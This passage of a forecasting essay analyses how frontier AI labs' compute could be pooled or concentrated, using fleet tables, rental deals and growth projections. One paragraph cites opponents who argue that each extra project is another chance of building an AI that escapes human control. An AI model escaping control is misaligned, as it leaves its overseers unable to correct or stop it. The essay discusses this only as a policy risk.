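Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the gain in speed would last. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and China might respond by centralizing its own work or trying harder to steal American models. Based on figures for the end of 2025, combining the five labs would give the equivalent of nine to 11 months of growth in the largest run, so a year's delay in setting up the project would cancel out that gain.

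Their greatest concern is the concentration of power. With no competing Western project, one organisation closely tied to the US government could keep the most capable AI for itself. Outsiders would have worse access to it, and fewer people would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. Checks and balances could help, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

Opponents reply that every extra project is another chance of building an AI that escapes human control, so a single careful project would be less risky. Others think centralizing would slow AI progress a great deal, which some of them would welcome. If it would, a takeoff model that gave a merged project all five labs' compute without accounting for the slowdown would overestimate the speed of progress.

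Davidson and Hadshar also describe a compromise in which a central project would do only pre-training and safety testing, then share near-frontier models with companies that would adapt and sell them. This would remove much of the duplicated pre-training without ending competition over products.

They don't think a single project is inevitable. Larger training runs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can pay for two projects. Anthropic's recent results show this is realistic. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, among other costs, despite having several strong rivals. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government that wants control can use contracts and partnerships instead.

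Some proposals go beyond the West. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a collaboration between governments. Forethought has published a note that tentatively calls such a project feasible and desirable and includes a draft treaty. It presents this work as unfinished.

### Is China combining its compute?

*AI 2027* assumes that China will move towards a single national effort. Dean estimates that China used 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 but put only a fifth of that, about 3% of the world total, into developing AGI. He expects the country's total share to stay around 12% through 2027. If all of it went to one project, that project would have about four times the share of world compute that China put into AGI in 2024, even though China's total share would be slightly smaller.

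That would put it close to the 15% to 20% he projects for each of the largest two or three companies. Four times is the upper limit on the gain from unification, since China would still need chips for its other AI services. There was little sign of unification in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released their own frontier models within weeks of each other.

### Can rivals share compute without merging?

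Labs can also rent chips to each other. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for about $1.25 billion a month, Epoch AI reports. By October 2026, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News, or about $33 billion a year on average.

SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. Google will pay its rival about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the $1.30 to $1.60 charged on long contracts in August 2025.

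The rented chips can make the renter's largest training run bigger without joining it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, which frees other chips for training. Renting therefore avoids some of the technical problems of combining distant fleets.

Renting compute to a rival doesn't necessarily lower the pooling ratio. Using the labs' December 2025 fleets, moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would leave the five labs' total at 6.13 million H100e and OpenAI's at 1.74 million, so the ratio between them would still be 3.5. If OpenAI had rented it instead, the ratio would have fallen to 3.0 (6.13 / 2.02).

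A lab can rent out a data center without leaving the race. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes the professor Ethan Mollick calling the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model". But *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Elon Musk saying that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Epoch estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, far more than its whole fleet six months earlier.

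A rental is also easier to reverse than a merger. Musk said SpaceX could take back the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison regards this condition as a new supply risk for Anthropic.

Most labs already depend on a few companies for compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two thirds of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Ownership is more concentrated than use because these companies divide many of their chips among competing labs.

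### Are the labs' shares of world compute growing?

All five labs' compute grew at least as fast as the world's in 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled, while theirs together grew 4.2-fold.

| Lab | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 5.7-fold |
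| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 3.0-fold |
| All five | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | 4.2-fold |

The pooling ratio was about 3.5 at both dates, although the leader by median estimate changed from DeepMind to OpenAI. The 2024 figures are rough. OpenAI's spending suggests it had about 506,000 H100e that year, which would have made it the leader and put the ratio at 3.1.

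Over 2024 and 2025 together, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI illustrates what this could lead to with two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and doubles in about two and a half years:

log 2 / log (4/3) = 2.4 years

Within five years they would have about 80%.

Figures from the second half of 2026 show both labs still growing quickly. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 will be about $29 billion, or 58% of what OpenAI planned to spend, up from 42% in 2025.

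The rest of the industry is also growing faster than expected. In May, Epoch assumed that the largest cloud companies would increase their capital spending by about 70% a year. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. Some of that money pays for data centers that aren't running yet, and some pays for capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic will use, but the faster spending makes a constant threefold growth rate for the world less certain.

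Chip deliveries are also growing. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. According to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻, he reasons that the two labs will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, when the world will be adding 50 gigawatts a year.

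The labs' reported plans are smaller. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. If OpenAI grew from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts, which fits the forecasts Epoch cites, the two labs would add 11 gigawatts in 2027, or 22% of Patel's world total. They would need to expand their plans considerably to reach half of that total.

### Does concentration reduce the duplication?

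The effect depends on which labs grow. The table starts from the December 2025 fleets and shows four ways OpenAI's share of world compute could double. Labs not mentioned keep the same share.

| Case | Five labs' share of world compute | OpenAI's share | Pooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 38% | 11% | 3.5 |
| All five labs double their shares | 77% | 22% | 3.5 |
| OpenAI doubles and Anthropic catches up with it | 64% | 22% | 2.9 |
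| OpenAI and Anthropic both double | 57% | 22% | 2.6 |
| Only OpenAI doubles | 49% | 22% | 2.3 |

If OpenAI and Anthropic both outgrow the other three labs, the ratio falls somewhat. But they remain rivals, so the ratio can't fall below 1.7 while Anthropic has the same fraction of OpenAI's compute as it had in December 2025, even if every other lab disappears. If Anthropic catches up, the lowest possible ratio is 2. Forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026 suggest that Anthropic is quite likely to catch up. The two companies could then own or rent most of the world's AI chips and still train two separate models of the same size.

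OpenAI's compute grows equally fast in all four cases. If its share doubles in 2.4 years while the world's compute triples each year, OpenAI's compute grows fourfold a year, or 28-fold over the whole period. When all five labs grow together, their pooled compute also grows 28-fold. When only OpenAI's share doubles, the pool grows 18-fold, so a forecaster who tracks the pool underestimates the growth of OpenAI's compute by a factor of about 1.6. OpenAI's compute grows faster than the world's only while its share is rising.

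### What happens when there is no more share to gain?

Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, their combined growth depends on how quickly the industry can make and install chips. Epoch estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

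Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute. Anthropic warns of chip shortages and delays in connecting data centers to power.

Dean expects chip factories to become a constraint after 2027, slowing annual growth in the number of chips made from 65% to about 25%. If chips keep improving by 35% a year, the computing power of each year's production would grow about 1.7-fold (1.25 × 1.35), compared with 2.2-fold before.

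A single lab could still outgrow the world by merging with its rivals, renting their compute or outbidding them for it. The pooling ratio would have to fall for this to happen. If the ratio started at 3.5 and the lab's share grew by a third each year, the lab would have all the compute in the pool after about four years (log 3.5 / log 1.33). Regulators and competitors would probably resist long before then.

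Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop AI progress. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years and replacing older ones with newer ones, and researchers would keep training new models with the compute they had.
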